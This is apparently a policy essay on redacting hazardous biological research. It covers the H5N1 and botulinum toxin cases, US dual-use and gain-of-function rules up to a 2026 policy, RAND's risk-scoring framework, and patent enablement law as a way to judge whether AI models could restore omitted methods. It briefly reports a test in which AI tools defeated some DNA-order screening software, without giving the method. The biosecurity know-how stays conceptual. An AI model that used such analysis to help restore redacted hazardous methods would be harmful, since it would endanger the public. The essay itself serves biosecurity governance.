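The board's members wrote in January 2012 that judging the risk meant considering "the intent and capability of those who wish to do harm". They then described the misuser as "some person, organization, or government", a phrase that covers every level of capability.

Dutch politicians were a little more specific in a debate on 8 March, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2012). The Christian Democrat Ormel raised the possibility that a terrorist organisation would use the study's data to produce the virus. Van Gerven, a Socialist, answered that this took highly specialised knowledge and equipment. He cited a virologist at Wageningen University who had said that an amateur could not do it in an afternoon. The virologist's remark did not address whether an organisation could do it, which was Ormel's concern.

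Tu repeated a saying among biosecurity specialists that scientists becoming terrorists are a greater danger than terrorists becoming scientists. His example was Bruce Ivins, who had spent decades on anthrax research in US government laboratories and whom the FBI identified as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. A scientist like Ivins could show a legitimate need for the full text and receive it, as could a national laboratory that was hiding a weapons programme.

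| Argument in 2011–12 | Reader in mind | Does it depend on the reader's skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Without the methods, a misuser cannot repeat the work (the board, at first) | Any hostile person, organisation or government | Yes. It fails for a reader who can restore the methods |
| Scientists could work out what was missing (WHO meeting) | A knowledgeable scientist | Yes. It covers more people if a model can lend them that knowledge |
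| An amateur could not do it anyway (Van Gerven) | An amateur with no laboratory | Partly. A model may supply knowledge but not equipment |
| A misuser could pass the access check (Tu) | A trained insider or a state laboratory | No. This reader already has the skill |
| Surveillance needs the data (WHO meeting, board majority) | A public health laboratory | Partly. A skilled laboratory might restore some of what it needs |
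| There is no system for sharing a restricted text | Anyone with a legitimate need | No |

The second argument in the table is an early version of the present worry about AI. According to the WHO's summary of the meeting, some participants said it "would not be difficult for knowledgeable scientists to determine the information" that the authors had removed, since the methods were not new. This was expert opinion, and nobody tested it on virologists who had seen only the redacted versions. The participants had read the full papers, and missing details look easier to guess when one already knows them.

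The same meeting held that health laboratories urgently needed the full text. This is hard to square with its claim that knowledgeable scientists could easily restore the missing parts, since scientists in flu surveillance could then do so too. Both claims can still be true, because a reader who works out how an experiment was done still lacks its results, and a health laboratory has to be sure that its data are right. But the meeting's conclusion overstates the need for full publication, the futility of redaction, or both.

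Who attended the meeting may also have mattered, since virologists naturally pictured a reader like themselves. Gerbrands, of the Dutch Freedom Party, complained in the March debate that the meeting had too many virologists, including the Rotterdam researchers, and hardly any security experts.

The request would probably have failed even without the arguments about readers' skill. Even if no one intent on misuse could have restored a single missing step, the government had no way to send the full text to a laboratory in Cairo or Hanoi. The outcome in 2012 is therefore very weak evidence about whether readers could have filled the gaps.

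### The toxin sequence

In 2013 researchers at California's health department reported a new type of botulinum toxin, a member of one of the most poisonous families known. They wrote that its genetic sequence differed substantially from those of the seven established types, and that the antitoxins for those types did not neutralise it. Because no treatment existed, the journal agreed to their request to publish without putting the sequence in a public database. The detail at issue was the sequence data, and the laboratory methods were not disputed.

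This redaction succeeded as an administrative act. The people who wanted the cut also held the data, so they only had to persuade an editor. They also acted before the sequence reached a public database, whereas Fouchier had already presented his results at a conference.

Lewis and colleagues explain that restricting access to the toxin and its sequence also limited how many groups could work on a treatment, even though the researchers had kept the details secret because there seemed to be no treatment. When other laboratories later received strains of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original findings about the sequence and showed that existing antitoxins worked. Until then, anyone who relied on the papers would have wrongly believed that medicine had no defence against the toxin.

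In a commentary on the reassessment, Keim accepted that scientists should limit the dangers of their work but also saw "an ethical imperative to enable others to counter potential harm with good". He warned against using such concerns to hold back competitors for professional or commercial reasons. Outsiders cannot easily tell that motive from honest caution, because in both cases the people who found the hazard also judged how serious it is and kept the evidence.

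The case is weaker evidence for full publication than it first appears. Independent laboratories settled the question after they received the bacterium, and a sequence in a database would not have let them test an antitoxin against it. If the Californian group had sent samples to two or three competent laboratories before publishing, it might have avoided most of the harm from withholding the sequence while still keeping it out of print. This needs only a few trusted recipients, so it is much easier to set up than the worldwide system that the H5N1 papers would have required.

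Lewis and colleagues leaned toward at least limited disclosure in this case, partly because of who might misuse the sequence. They saw the worst outcome as a weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, and thought a group without state backing would need considerable sophistication to turn the sequence into a weapon, though they noted in 2018 that the difficulty was steadily falling. Their advice therefore depends on the reader's skill and would have to change if AI models or cheaper equipment lowered the sophistication required. Their complaint about the lost research on treatments applies regardless of who might misuse the sequence.

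### Attacks that nobody saw

The National Academies committee wrote in 2017 that there had been no public report of a serious biosecurity incident in the United States since the anthrax letters of 2001. By then the H5N1 papers had been in print for five years. The lack of reported incidents is consistent with the view that publishing those papers did no harm, but also with the view that withholding the toxin sequence kept people safe.

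Five years without an attack are weak evidence for either view. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a publication raises the annual chance of an attack tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. The chance of seeing no attack in five years then falls only from 99.5% to 95.1%. An observer would almost certainly see no attack in either case, and would need many decades of records, or hundreds of similar papers, to notice the difference.

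The drawbacks of redaction are much easier to observe than its benefits. Fouchier's delay can be dated, the licence dispute produced two judgments, and the mistake about the toxin is in the scientific literature. Someone who gave up on misusing the research because the methods section was missing would have had no reason to tell anyone. A history of such cases will therefore make redaction look as if it has only drawbacks, whatever it prevented. These two cases do show that a government cannot improvise controlled access in a few months, and that a hazard outsiders cannot check may turn out to be smaller than its discoverers believed.

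In the board's second decision, the majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term by the readers of 2012. Even if the majority was right, that conclusion does not cover people who now read the same papers with an AI model.

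## How research rules define a dangerous result

The first US policy on dual-use research came out on 29 March 2012, the day the biosecurity board began its second meeting on the H5N1 papers. The government has redefined a dangerous result several times since then. Some of its definitions depend on what readers could do with a result, while others depend only on what the researchers make. Redaction matters only under the first kind, because removing the methods makes a paper less useful to readers but does not affect a virus that already exists.

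### From dangerous knowledge to dangerous organisms

The 2012 policy covered federally funded projects, and a second policy, in September 2014, required research institutions to look for risky work themselves. Under both policies, a project needed review if it used a listed pathogen or toxin and seemed likely to produce one of seven listed outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily. Reviewers then judged whether other people could misapply the project's products, including the knowledge it generated.

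Also in 2014, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The pause covered experiments that could make viruses such as flu, SARS or MERS more harmful or contagious. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and, according to *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017), added a layer of review for grants proposing such work. The magazine Reason (2025) reports that the review panel saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. The panel was concerned with the virus an experiment might create, regardless of who might later read about it.

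A May 2024 policy included both approaches, in two categories summarised by Atanda and colleagues. Category 1 kept the dual-use test for work with listed agents. Category 2 covered experiments that might make a potential pandemic pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. Funding agencies still decided which experiments needed the tougher review. Biosafety advocates would prefer that a body outside the departments that fund the work make that decision, according to Reason.

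On 5 May 2025, an executive order by President Trump called for a replacement policy. NIH then announced that it would suspend support for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes an infectious agent or toxin better at causing disease or at spreading, according to a notice the University of Maine passed on to its researchers. NIH would end support for such work by foreign institutions in countries of concern or without adequate oversight. The replacement policy followed on 20 July 2026.

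| Date | Rule | What makes research dangerous | Does it depend on the reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | Dual-use policies | Other people could misapply the knowledge or products | Yes |
| 2014 to 2017 | Funding pause | The experiment could make certain viruses more harmful or contagious | No |
| 2017 | Extra review of grants | The grant proposes making such viruses more dangerous | No |
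| 2024 | Combined policy | Either misapplied knowledge or an enhanced pandemic pathogen | Only in category 1 |
| 2025 | Executive order and NIH notice | The work makes an agent more harmful or contagious | No |
| 2026 | Current policy | The work has one of seven outcomes and could seriously damage society | Only through a phrase about information hazards |

### What counts as a minor modification

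The 2024 policy, as quoted by Atanda and colleagues, defines dual-use research of concern as research that yields knowledge, information, products or technologies that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification". The result must pose a significant threat, and reviewers judge it on "current understanding". The definition leaves open who does the modifying. A student may be unable to make a change that a specialist would find minor, but may manage it after asking a capable model one question. The same paper can therefore come to meet the definition as models improve.

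Suppose a food laboratory discovers conditions in which a blue mould spreads from loaf to loaf. The mould is harmless to eat, but nobody wants to buy the bread, and officials regard the ruin of the country's bread as a significant threat. The laboratory publishes the finding but leaves out the conditions. A saboteur without AI would have to try up to 200 combinations of conditions, at one a day. No reviewer would call six months of experiments a minor modification, so the redacted paper is safe under the older test. A second saboteur asks a language model, which suggests five combinations, including one that works. Five days of trials are much easier to call minor, so the same redacted paper now counts as dual-use research of concern.

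A reviewer who applies the test to a redacted paper therefore needs both knowledge of mould and evidence about what current models can restore.

An agency could avoid the problem by assuming an expert reader from the start. The redacted mould paper would then have failed even before language models existed, because an expert could also have picked out a few likely combinations. But few redactions would then make a paper safe, and officials would have to treat far more research as dangerous. The older test leaves room for redaction only if the people to worry about are less skilled than experts, and a capable model helps those people most.

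Some participants in the workshop mentioned earlier noted that sometimes the only modification needed is to find information that was obscure, which AI systems make easy (National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025).

### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes with a biological agent:

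1. making its effects more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making it resist treatment or prevention, or escape detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

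The older policies listed almost the same outcomes, but a listed outcome only triggered a review. The new policy also drops the list of agents. A footnote adds mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. The seventh outcome would rule out federal money for repeating the 1918 flu reconstruction, whose publication the board approved in 2005.

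Research with one of these outcomes falls under the ban only if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Whether the ban applies depends almost entirely on that requirement, because the policy defines a biological agent so broadly. The definition covers any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, so it includes the blue mould, and making the mould spread more easily is the fourth outcome. If the loss of bread would seriously harm the economy, the policy bars the government from funding the experiment, regardless of whether the laboratory would have left the experimental conditions out of the paper or who would have read it.

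Stopping an experiment gives protection that redaction cannot, because a capable AI reader has no result to restore. But the ban applies only to federal funding, and it doesn't affect papers already in print. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and according to the policy, stopping all such research would take new legislation.

The policy defines significant negative societal consequences as substantial damage to areas such as public health, agriculture or the economy, "which could include an information hazard". It does not define an information hazard or describe the reader who would exploit one. A reviewer could therefore count the spread of information about the blue mould's growing conditions as the damage, and would again have to decide how capable the saboteur is.

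Under the policy, research has the potential for an outcome if people with relevant scientific expertise would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". A specialist in mould can judge whether an experiment will make the mould spread, but may not know whether a language model could work out the experimental conditions from a redacted paper. The policy lists more than a dozen fields for the new review body, including cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. It does not list AI, although the body may add other fields.

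The researcher must first state in writing whether a proposal meets the definitions. If it might, a panel of at least five people at the institution helps weigh the risks and benefits. A single independent body then recommends whether to fund it, normally within 90 days. That body may also check up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers said did not meet the definitions. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of new life-science funding.

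Researchers whose project has passed this review must halt it if "the research or context changes" in a way that increases the risk. The release of a model that can restore redacted methods might be such a change, though the policy gives no examples. The government is required to review the policy only once every four years. The guidance could list the changes in AI that should prompt a project's panel to review it again.

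### Research done only on a computer

The policy does not regulate purely computational research, even when researchers use AI to design new biological agents, except for work involving "entities of concern". This means work in a country of concern, or work abroad by an institution or individual of concern. The ordinary rules apply once someone proposes to make the designed agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration had warned a year earlier that AI could help malicious actors make harmful pathogens. In response to that risk, the policy assigns a group of officials from several agencies to monitor AI in biology.

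Under this clause, a team that only calculated how the blue mould might spread could accept federal money and publish its prediction in full. A saboteur with an oven and some bread could then test it. There is a reason for the clause. Many participants at the National Academies workshop thought that computational models often pose no risk alone and become worrying when someone combines them with other tools or data. Someone who read a prediction about a dangerous virus would still have to do difficult laboratory work, which the policy controls when the government pays for it. The protection is weaker when the laboratory work is easy or done without government funding.

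### Missing guidance and mixed reactions

The policy sets two timetables. Its opening section gives department heads 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue guidance. A later section gives funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to send guidance to research institutions. The review body was due by 18 October 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, mentions only the 120 days and keeps flagged projects on hold until both the guidance and the review body exist. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described these projects as paused. It is unclear whether the agencies met their October and November deadlines.

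Some scientists who favour strict rules dislike these, including Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long argued for tighter control of risky pathogen research. In 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, he calls the policy so uncertain in practice that it could be either too lax or too strict. The wording supports his criticism, because two officials who agreed on what an experiment would do could still disagree on whether the consequences were "significant". They must also weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, according to a footnote.

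Gigi Gronvall, who answered questions about likely misusers at the National Academies workshop, says the policy is meant to frighten people away from all research on infectious disease. 虎嗅网 reports that the government paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The pauses also affected some antibody research. Officials applied the 2025 order widely, but the new review body could still let many of the projects resume.

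The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but argues that shutting down such broadly defined categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) make a similar objection.

Officials defend the policy as a simplification. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a web page from the health department's preparedness office, says the policy replaces several complex and subjective standards with a single clear one. It adds that the government does not intend to impede basic or applied research or its publication. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presents the explicit ban as the first of its kind and as part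 of a promise of transparent oversight.

The officials can reasonably claim to have one standard, because a single review body and central approval of every agency's plans should make decisions more consistent. They have a weaker case for calling that standard clear while researchers are still waiting to learn what "significant" means. Both sides are mainly arguing about which experiments to fund, so an institution that has already done a hazardous study needs another way to decide how much to publish.

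### Scoring a disclosure

The framework that Atanda and colleagues wrote for RAND in October 2025 is meant to guide that decision. It keeps the older "minor modification" test and adds a procedure. While planning a project, the researcher spends up to half an hour on a form about what hazardous information the project may produce, who could exploit it and what good it could do. A longer form is due within eight weeks of the project's start, and the team completes both forms again before publishing.

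The team uses four of the answers to score likelihood from 1 to 5, and others to score consequences. It averages each set, adjusts the averages by a fixed procedure and looks up the pair in the five-by-five grid to classify the project as low, intermediate, high or critical risk.

The scoring does not explicitly account for readers who use AI. The framework treats AI as a field of potentially hazardous research, like mirror life. Its example of someone who misused research is a human reader, al-Qaeda's deputy leader Ayman al-Zawahiri, who began an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. His group had the unredacted papers but never carried out the attack it planned, so the case is weak evidence that redaction would have prevented one.

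A careful assessor can still take AI into account, since the forms cover possible misusers and how accessible the information is. But averaging the answers may hide much of AI's effect. If a capable model raises one likelihood answer from 1 to 5 and leaves the other three at 1, the average rises only to 2. The scale is also coarse at the bottom, because RAND took it from a US intelligence directive and merged the two lowest ranges into one that runs up to 20%. In the earlier table of invented readers, the person with no model had a 2% chance of success with the redacted paper and the person whose model fills gaps had a 9% chance, but both would score 1 on this scale.

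For research that scores in the intermediate category, the framework relies on the team cutting hazardous methods or data, but none of the five scoring steps involves scoring the redacted version. It would be easy to add a step in which the team estimates the likelihood again for someone who has only the redacted paper and a good open-weight model. If the estimate hardly fell, the cut would have achieved little, and the team would have to choose between full publication and the restricted sharing that the framework advises for high risks.

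Atanda and colleagues call the framework "living" and expect to revise the forms as new threats appear, so RAND could adopt such a step. A revision would not help with papers RAND had already published. RAND designed the framework for its own biosecurity centre and tried it on invented scenarios and its own projects. Atanda and colleagues warn that laboratories will probably find it insufficient.

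### When reviewers disagree

Even with a good form, people have to make the judgement, and they may disagree. Microsoft and Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, tested whether AI tools could defeat the software that checks such orders for dangerous sequences. Some of the software failed, so the report on the test was a possible hazard, and reviewers discussed it at length before it was published.

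Diggans told the National Academies workshop that the reviewers' opinions varied widely and matched their personal tolerance of risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence, because writers cut material from such a report until everyone is satisfied. He didn't say how many reviewers there were or how many cuts they asked for, so this is one participant's impression of one review. But the process he described would favour caution even if no reviewer were unusually nervous. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 10% chance of wanting a particular paragraph removed. The chance that at least one objects is 27% with three reviewers and 65% with ten.

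Such a veto does little good when a capable model can reconstruct the paragraph. But a reviewer who overestimates AI may approve a detail that no model could have supplied. Diggans added that reviewers often cannot test their fears, because nobody will make a suspect protein to find out whether it would be a good weapon. He wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards and formal norms for deciding which ones are significant.

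Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which develops AI models of proteins, found by contrast that his company's outside reviewers agreed fairly easily. He thought this might be because the company had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks instead of imagined ones. That instruction probably reduces disagreement, but it also excludes the danger that a better model will fill a paper's gaps in two years. Editors could instead ask all the reviewers to consider the same reader, such as a biology graduate with a particular open-weight model and no laboratory colleagues, though they might still disagree about what that person could do.

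### What journals and preprint servers must do

The U.S. Government policy imposes no such procedure on journals. Authors must describe their precautions, any limits on information that came with their funding, and the status of their institution's review, but only if the journal tells them to identify covered research in their cover letters. Journals "should consider" setting up reviews for potentially dangerous gain-of-function papers, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. The policy paragraph containing these suggestions gives no test for deciding what to remove.

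A funder can intervene earlier, because the safety plan for a reviewed project may include telling a journal about the work before submitting the manuscript. Early notice would give editors time to find suitable reviewers and agree on what kind of reader to assume before anything is public. But this covers only the few projects that go through federal review, and it leaves out purely computational work with no proposed laboratory stage.

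Participants at the National Academies workshop generally considered journals safer than other outlets because they have editors, expert reviewers and ways to withdraw a paper. One participant thought these safeguards had failed when *Cell* published a 2025 paper on a bat coronavirus. Participants worried more about preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, because the servers work quickly and lack clear guidelines for assessing risk. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said some developers of biological AI tools skip journals and preprint servers and post their models and results on their own websites.

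One participant noted that a decision to publish openly, unlike a decision to withhold, cannot be reversed later. Peer review usually starts after a preprint has gone online, so the full methods may have been public for months by the time a journal's reviewers ask for details to be removed.

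## Enablement, the patent test of a sufficient disclosure

Patent offices, unlike journals, have an agreed test of whether a reader could act on a text, because they want the reader to succeed. An inventor gets a monopoly for a limited time and in return publishes how to make and use the invention. Taft's *Supreme Court Affirms Federal Circuit's Decision*, a law firm's commentary, quotes a Supreme Court passage saying that when the monopoly ends, the knowledge passes to the people, "who are thus enabled without restriction to practice it".

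A patent must let a skilled reader make and use the invention without undue experimentation. Lawyers call this requirement enablement, and an inventor who leaves out a necessary step can lose the patent. Someone who redacts a hazardous paper is trying to produce a text that fails this test. The United States has had the requirement since 1790, so its patent disputes record which omissions stop a skilled reader and which only slow one down.

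### A glue recipe with a gap

The skilled person is imaginary, and patent lawyers assume this person has ordinary ability and knows the field's literature but is not very inventive. In a dispute, experts for each side testify about what this person would have known and tried.

Suppose an inventor seeks a patent on a wood glue made from 100 grams of milk protein, 250 grams of water and some baking soda, but does not give the amount of baking soda. That omission alone does not defeat the patent. An ordinary glue maker knows that similar glues take between 5 and 15 grams, and could test every whole number of grams in 11 batches. At one batch a day, with each joint drying overnight, the work takes 11 days. A court would probably consider that routine. It would probably not accept the omission if the glue worked only when the amount was right to within a hundredth of a gram and each joint took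 six months to cure.

US courts decide such questions with eight factors from *In re Wands*, a 1988 decision of the Federal Circuit, the court that hears patent appeals. That case was about antibodies, and the court accepted that screening many of them was routine in the field. The table applies the factors to the glue.

| Wands factor | Glue maker without a model | Glue maker with a language model |
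|---|---|---|
| Amount of experimentation needed | Up to 11 batches | Perhaps three, if the model guesses well |
| Guidance in the text | Every ingredient, and all but one quantity | The same |
| Working examples | One joint that held a stated weight | The same |
| Nature of the invention | A simple mixture | The same |
| State of earlier knowledge | Old recipes with 5 to 15 grams | The same recipes, easier to find |
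| Skill of people in the field | A trained glue maker | Higher, if courts assume that glue makers use models |
| Predictability of the field | The glue changes gradually with the amount | The same, unless the model predicts better than people do |
| Breadth of the claims | One wood glue | The same |

Judges weigh the factors together rather than adding up a score. A model mostly affects the amount of experimentation needed, and only where its predictions are good. If the glue responded erratically to baking soda, the model could keep producing amounts to try, but the glue maker would still have to test each one by letting a joint dry.

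### Claiming more than the text teaches

The breadth of the claims, the last factor in the table, decided *Amgen v. Sanofi*, the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on enablement. Amgen had patented antibodies that lower cholesterol by blocking the protein PCSK9. Snell & Wilmer's *Supreme Court Holds Patents Must Enable Full Scope of Invention* explains that the patents disclosed 26 antibodies by their amino-acid sequences but claimed any antibody that worked similarly.

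Amgen said scientists could find the others in two ways. They could follow a "roadmap" of generating many antibodies and testing each one, or they could start from an antibody known to work, swap some of its amino acids for similar ones, and test the result. The Court dismissed both as "little more than two research assignments", according to Locke Lord (2023), another law firm. A patent may leave the reader some testing to do, but Amgen had left almost all of the class for others to discover.

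The justices relied partly on *Holland Furniture v. Perkins Glue* (1928), which Arnall Golden Gregory's *Patent Enablement and the Scope of Disclosure* lists among the older cases behind the ruling. Perkins had made a starch glue that held veneer as well as animal glue did, and then claimed all starch glues that performed as well. The recipe worked, but a competitor who wanted to explore the rest of the claim would have had to test one starch after another. Similarly, the inventor of the milk glue could state the missing quantity and still lose a patent on every glue that holds wood.

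### An earlier text has less to prove

An invention has to be new, so an earlier text that discloses it defeats the patent. Courts require the earlier text to be enabling too, but the standard is much lower than the one they apply to the patent.

Agilent, which makes laboratory equipment, held two patents on chemically modified guide RNA, the molecule that leads the CRISPR gene-editing system to its target. Synthego, a competitor, challenged them before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the patent office's tribunal. Synthego relied on an application that the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred had filed in August 2014, less than four months before Agilent's earliest filing. Pioneer had proposed the same kinds of modification, but its main examples appeared to be prophetic, describing experiments as planned rather than done. The board cancelled every claim in both patents, most because Pioneer had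 already disclosed the invention and the rest because they were obvious from Pioneer's application and other articles.

Judge Prost upheld that decision for the Federal Circuit in *Agilent Technologies, Inc. v. Synthego Corp* (June 2025). She explained that an earlier text need enable only one embodiment, or version, of what the patent claims, and need not prove that this version works. Courts also presume that the earlier text is enabling, so Agilent had to show that it was not.

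Agilent argued that Pioneer's application covered "over a quadrillion quadrillion" possible combinations, many of them useless. The court answered that the number of combinations did not matter if a skilled person could make one suitable guide without undue experimentation. Pioneer had named particular sequences, and chemists had used the same modifications for decades to protect RNA in other systems. The presumption has limits. In an older case that Prost distinguished, the Federal Circuit found an earlier patent not enabling because it named hundreds or thousands of compounds and gave only vague advice on doses.

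Agilent asked the Supreme Court to reconsider both the presumption and the rule that an earlier text needs no proof of efficacy. On 30 March 2026 the Court refused to hear the case, as Mealey's *Supreme Court Rejects Cert Bid For CRISPR Patent Validity Ruling* (2026) reports. The refusal sets no precedent but leaves the Federal Circuit's rules in force. Arguments that an earlier text is not enabling have rarely succeeded in recent years, according to White & Case's *Federal Circuit reinforces standard for prior art enablement in CRISPR dispute*.

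The presumption may become harder to defend as AI produces more technical text. Crouch (2025), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot of Prior-Art Enablement*, warns of billions of speculative disclosures that sound reasonable but have little grounding in reality. Someone could ask a model for a million variations on a guide RNA and post them all, though nobody could tell in advance which ones worked. Years later, a company challenging a patent could search them for one that matched the patented invention, and courts would presume that it was enabling.

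A person who wants to misuse a text is in a position more like Synthego's than Agilent's, because one working version is enough. But Synthego already knew from Agilent's patents which version mattered when it opened Pioneer's application, while a misuser with a list of a million suggestions has no such guide.

Readers of an earlier text also become more skilled over time. The board judged Pioneer's application by what a skilled person could have done with it in December 2014, when Agilent first filed. Researchers had published the use of guide RNA with CRISPR only in mid-2012, but the board found that substantial research had followed. The same text, if published in 2012, might have enabled nothing at first and passed the test two years later. In a patent dispute, though, gains in skill after the challenged patent's filing date do not count.

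### If the skilled person had a model

If courts assumed that the skilled person had a language model, inventors could write shorter patent descriptions, because the model would supply details that they now have to explain. More inventions would also be unpatentable as obvious, meaning that a skilled person could have reached them from earlier knowledge with a reasonable expectation of success.

If a model can supply the amount of baking soda missing from the milk glue recipe, the incomplete recipe is enabling. A slightly better model might supply the entire recipe when someone asks for a wood glue made from milk, in which case the glue is probably obvious and the inventor has nothing to patent. The inventor therefore benefits only while the model can complete the recipe but can't produce it without the inventor's text.

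Obviousness corresponds roughly to p₀ in the earlier measure of hazard, the skilled person's chance of succeeding with no paper, and enablement to p₂, the chance with the full paper. A valid patent needs a low p₀ and a high p₂, so the law requires a text that greatly improves an ordinary reader's chance of success.

Masur and Ouellette (2025), in *Disclosure Puzzles in Patent Law*, worry that people who have invented nothing could use generative AI to obtain patents without giving the public a real disclosure. Courts cannot confine each patent to the exact thing its owner made, because such a patent would be nearly worthless, but they also have to stop people from claiming what they never invented. Preventing such claims would be harder if the law assumed that the skilled reader had a model. An applicant could submit a sketch that a model had written, then argue that any competent reader's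 model could work out the rest.

In *Flash of Inspiration*, Perritt (2026) considers the risk that AI makes everything obvious. He describes a proposal to replace the skilled person with a "computer having ordinary skill in the art" and expects patents to survive it. He thinks AI can reproduce the patient experimentation of a Thomas Edison but not the sudden insight of a Nikola Tesla, so inventions that come from such insight will stay patentable.

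AI models have found new attacks in cryptography in the past year, which undercuts Perritt's confidence about what AI cannot do. The distinction would also be hard to apply, because a court sees the invention and not the moment of insight, and US patent law forbids judges to refuse a patent because of how the inventor arrived at it. Perritt makes a stronger case when he asks whether anyone could have predicted the result from earlier knowledge, but that test leaves open how much a better model could predict. If he is wrong about AI's limits, companies may respond as one of his fictional engineers suggests and rely more on trade secrets, leaving the public with no published description of those inventions.

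For now, the US patent office has not changed its definition of the skilled person. Messinger, in *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool*, reports that officials require the office's own AI tools to apply a conventional standard for obviousness, without assuming that the skilled person uses a wide-ranging AI tool. The officials said they were following the case law. Their statement covered only obviousness, so it does not settle how much a patent must disclose to be enabling. If courts kept the conventional skilled person for obviousness but let that person use an AI model for enablement, applicants could disclose less and still meet the old standard of inventiveness.

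A European appeal board has rejected the simpler shortcut of asking a chatbot what the skilled person would think. In decision T 1193/23 of April 2025, about a spinning machine patent, the board held that ChatGPT's answers do not represent the skilled person's understanding. According to IPPT's *ChatGPT cannot be considered representative of the skilled person* (2025), the board reasoned that the user does not know what data the model learned from and that its answers can change with the context and wording of the question. The board also mentioned the relevant point in time, which matters because a current model asked about a 2015 patent may have learned from the patent itself or from later work.

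These are good reasons to distrust a chatbot as a witness, but they don't reduce the hazard. A misuser needs only an answer that works, even if it came from an obscure document or the tenth rewording of the question and doesn't represent ordinary understanding in the field. Patent offices can also decide, as a matter of law, that the skilled person has no model, but an editor worried about harm has to consider actual readers, including those who use one.

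### A text can fail the test and still be hazardous

Amgen's patents contained 26 complete antibody sequences, but they were invalid because Amgen had claimed a much larger class than the text enabled. Readers could still use the 26 sequences. If the patents had covered poisons instead of medicines, those sequences would have been dangerous even though the text did not enable the rest of the class.

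Experimentation that a court considers "undue" also would not necessarily stop someone who intends harm. In the bread mould example, a saboteur without AI faced up to 200 days of trials. A court might well call that undue and cancel a patent on the method, but a patient saboteur could still complete the trials, and a group of 20 could finish them in ten days.

Patent law also assumes a reader of ordinary skill, so a method that only the best tenth of specialists could complete from the text would probably fail the test. That tenth matters most to a hazard assessment if any of them might misuse the method. Enablement is also judged as of the filing date, so a patent application that did not enable the invention in 2020 still fails even if a model can fill the gap in 2026. Hazard can change after publication, so a journal that redacted a paper in 2020 has to consider whether a later model could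 fill in what was removed.

Most patents enable their inventions fully and endanger nobody, so passing the test is little evidence of harm. An editor could still use the Wands factors to examine a redacted paper. The factors separate questions that a phrase such as "minor modification" combines, including how much guidance the paper still gives, whether the field is predictable, and how many trials a reader would still need. The editor would have to assume the skill of the most capable likely misuser, aided by any AI model that person could get, rather than ordinary skill, and repeat the assessment when models improve.

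### Inventions that words cannot convey

A complete text may still not be enough when the invention is a living thing. One of Corteva's patents covers a line of corn called TC1507, which carries a bacterial gene that protects it from insects. Its makers shot DNA into plant cells, and the DNA landed at a random place in the genome, so anyone who repeated the procedure would get a different plant.

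Inventors usually solve this problem by depositing seeds in a public collection, but Corteva had not deposited any for TC1507. A competitor, Inari, argued that the original 2004 application was therefore not enabling. If Inari was right, the patent could not keep its 2004 date, and the version of the application published in 2006 would count as an earlier text that invalidated the patent.

The Patent Trial and Appeal Board agreed at the preliminary stage that the words alone did not let a skilled person recreate the corn. It nevertheless rejected Inari's challenge in its final decision, which Oblon's *Deposit of biological material is not always necessary* dates to 18 November 2025. *Enablement, Commercial Availability, and the Durability of Agro-Biotech Patents* (Tatangelo, Predazzi and Caruso, 2025) summarises evidence that farmers had grown TC1507 commercially since 2003 and sold the harvest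 without contractual restrictions. A skilled person could buy grain and identify the right corn with known tests. The board held that an inventor need not deposit material that is known and readily available to the public when the patent issues.

Kock (2026), in *What the Inari vs. Corteva case really tells us about enablement*, objects that the corn should have been available when the application was filed. Otherwise, he argues, inventors could patent science fiction and make it real later. Kock is a senior vice president at Inari, but he wrote in a personal capacity and had no part in the case, and his point about timing does not depend on his employer. He adds that the patent's owner had told the European Patent Office that the corn was not publicly available at the priority date in 2003, because contracts stopped growers from analysing it. The two positions do not strictly contradict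 each other, since the American board was considering availability by 2006, but the answer can depend heavily on the date used.

Even a deposited seed does not help a challenger who has not examined it. In a separate dispute, Inari argued that an inbred corn line was obvious, but the board refused to hear the argument because Inari had not sequenced the deposited seed, which defined the plant. *Genetic Patents Catch-22* (Crouch, 2025) reports Inari's complaint that sequencing the seed would have meant risking an infringement lawsuit. The Federal Circuit denied Inari's petition in December 2025, mainly because Inari had raised its constitutional arguments too late, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2025).

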